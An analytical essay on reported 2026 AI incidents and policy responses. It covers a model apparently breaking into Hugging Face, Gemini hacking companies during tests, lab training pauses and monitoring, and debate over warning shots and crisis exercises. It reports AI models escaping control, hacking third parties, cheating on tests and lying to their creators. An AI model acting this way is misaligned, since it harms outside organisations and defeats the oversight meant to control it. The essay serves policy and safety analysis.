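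In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It also extended its monitoring of models in training and testing, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. OpenAI did not answer Reuters' question about when the slowdown had begun (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, though Axios cautioned in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last.

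Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had already investigated the OpenAI incident. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* reports that Google kept its cases quiet for months, and the company confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* published the story.

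The British government's AI Security Institute found an incident in its own testing and reported it on August 4. The American government mostly relied on the companies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it would delay a model called Astra. After a summit in September, the US government announced a channel to China for AI incidents, and in December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The channel and the audit agreement are more concrete than a speech, but it is too early to tell whether either will be useful.

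No law required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Booth explains that the new laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This high threshold prevents many false alarms, but it also excludes nearly all incidents that could serve as early warnings.

Most American adults in the Annenberg survey wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, but one survey cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind, because that would require asking the same questions before and after July.

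### What exercise players had wanted

Some of these actions resemble what officials had asked for in AI crisis exercises.

| What players asked for | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faster tracing of AI attacks | OpenAI linked the attack to its models four days after Hugging Face announced it |
| Triggers agreed in advance | OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule for severe alerts |
| Independent experts | METR investigated at OpenAI and agreed to do so at Anthropic |
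| Ways to isolate compromised machines | OpenAI began separating risky work from the internet |
| A channel to China | The US government announced one |

The 30-minute rule is the most interesting of these. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within half an hour that the alert is false. Before July, tests continued unless someone had a reason to stop them. With the lower threshold, OpenAI will catch more real problems and halt more harmless work, which seems a reasonable tradeoff when the alternative is another break-in.

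The resemblance does not show that the exercises had any influence, because any company that had just lost control of its models would want better monitoring and a faster way to stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic attribute the changes to the incidents and to their models' growing abilities, and neither credits an exercise. Most of the changes protect the companies' own research systems. An official responsible for water plants still has no list of vulnerable sites and no quick way to identify whose agent is restarting the pumps.

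Anthropic's preparations before the incidents had a gap familiar from Exercise Cygnus. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to improve security and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside firms, and that is where the incidents happened.

### Whether warning shots work

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", but others disagreed about what it showed, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several reasons for playing it down, including that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and that AI models had been cheating on tests for years, but concludes that this really was a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) going rogue. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other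 third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, had argued that such confusion is the normal result. Elmore argued that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Elmore's example is the release of ChatGPT. Elmore changed careers in response because of earlier thinking about what it would imply if a computer could hold a conversation, while most people were surprised and then got used to it.

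This is a good argument for some kind of rehearsal, but not obviously for the usual kind. Elmore prefers teaching people a general view of AI risk to giving them particular scenarios, which they may take for predictions. Someone who expects a rogue AI to attack a power grid might dismiss one that cheats on a test. People who have imagined an event thoroughly may also find it less shocking when it happens, which is in tension with the argument. Some people played down the Hugging Face incident partly on the grounds that everyone should have expected it.

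Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they wrote in August 2025 that people had once expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. When AI models did both in experiments, the response was mostly indifference. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each new attempt to seem like old news because it goes only slightly further than the last. They also think a clear disaster would probably involve a fairly weak AI, so companies could cite the disaster as a reason to build better AI for defence.

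Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with COVID-19. Whatever started the pandemic, it should have been an ideal occasion to ban the riskiest research on viruses, but governments mostly did not. Governments can also use a shock for unrelated purposes. The United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should prepare now to use a warning if one comes, which is close to Elmore's position.

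Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast was only moderately accurate in 2026. The incidents made headlines, and OpenAI took them seriously enough to delay training at considerable cost. But OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, which is roughly the response they predicted. None of the companies stopped developing more capable AI.

Others argue that concern about AI grows even without a disaster, as people learn more about it and see its effects on jobs. They also think politicians will act before a catastrophe if they realise they could die in it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) appeared on June 4, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, which gives this view some support. Anthropic's reason was that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human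 oversight, and the signers of the July letter also gave automated AI research as their main concern.

### Earlier shocks and agreements

Shocks have led to international agreements before, but mostly to narrow ones that people had already been working on. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, which they had been negotiating since 1958. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents with cross-border effects. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. None of these agreements reduced the number of warheads or reactors.

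Countries can also agree without a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed one there. Some near disasters lead to nothing because nobody hears about them, like the false Soviet missile warning of September 1983, which stayed secret until the 1990s. These are famous cases, so they cannot show how often a shock produces an agreement. But they suggest that it helps to have a draft ready and to make the incident public, which supports the July letter and counts against Google's months of silence.

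### Why the year cannot settle the question

People who responded strongly to the incidents had often read AI scenarios or taken part in exercises, but the rehearsal may not be why they responded. Many of them read scenarios or work at AI companies because they were already worried about AI. Even if every signer of the July letter had played Intelligence Rising, the game might have made no difference to any of them.

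The causes of these responses are also hard to separate because so much happened at once. In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Anthropic's call for a pause, the incidents and the letter followed, all during the campaign for the November midterm elections. OpenAI attributes its slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Astra had nothing to do with the incident, so OpenAI might have delayed some of its work even if no model had escaped.

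Rehearsal can affect how people respond to warnings, but warnings can also prompt rehearsal. In October, the company executives who were planning for a public revolt assumed that a disaster could come soon, and the summer's incidents had given them good reason to think so. If the best-prepared companies are later found to have held the most exercises, researchers will need to check whether the exercises or the preparedness came first.

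Better records would help show whether exercises prepare people for real warnings. The most useful would be a dated note, written when a decision was made, that cites an exercise as the reason for it. For example, a security team might note that it stopped a test because the same pattern had come up in a drill in March. Companies could also record who had taken part in which exercises before an incident, and how long each team took to report the first sign of trouble, a step that took weeks at OpenAI.

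The 30-minute rule could provide the rest of the data. If OpenAI published how often staff paused work under it, how many pauses were unnecessary, and which problems staff still missed, researchers could estimate false alarms as well as misses. They could then compare teams that had practised with teams that had not, ideally after choosing at random which teams would practise first.
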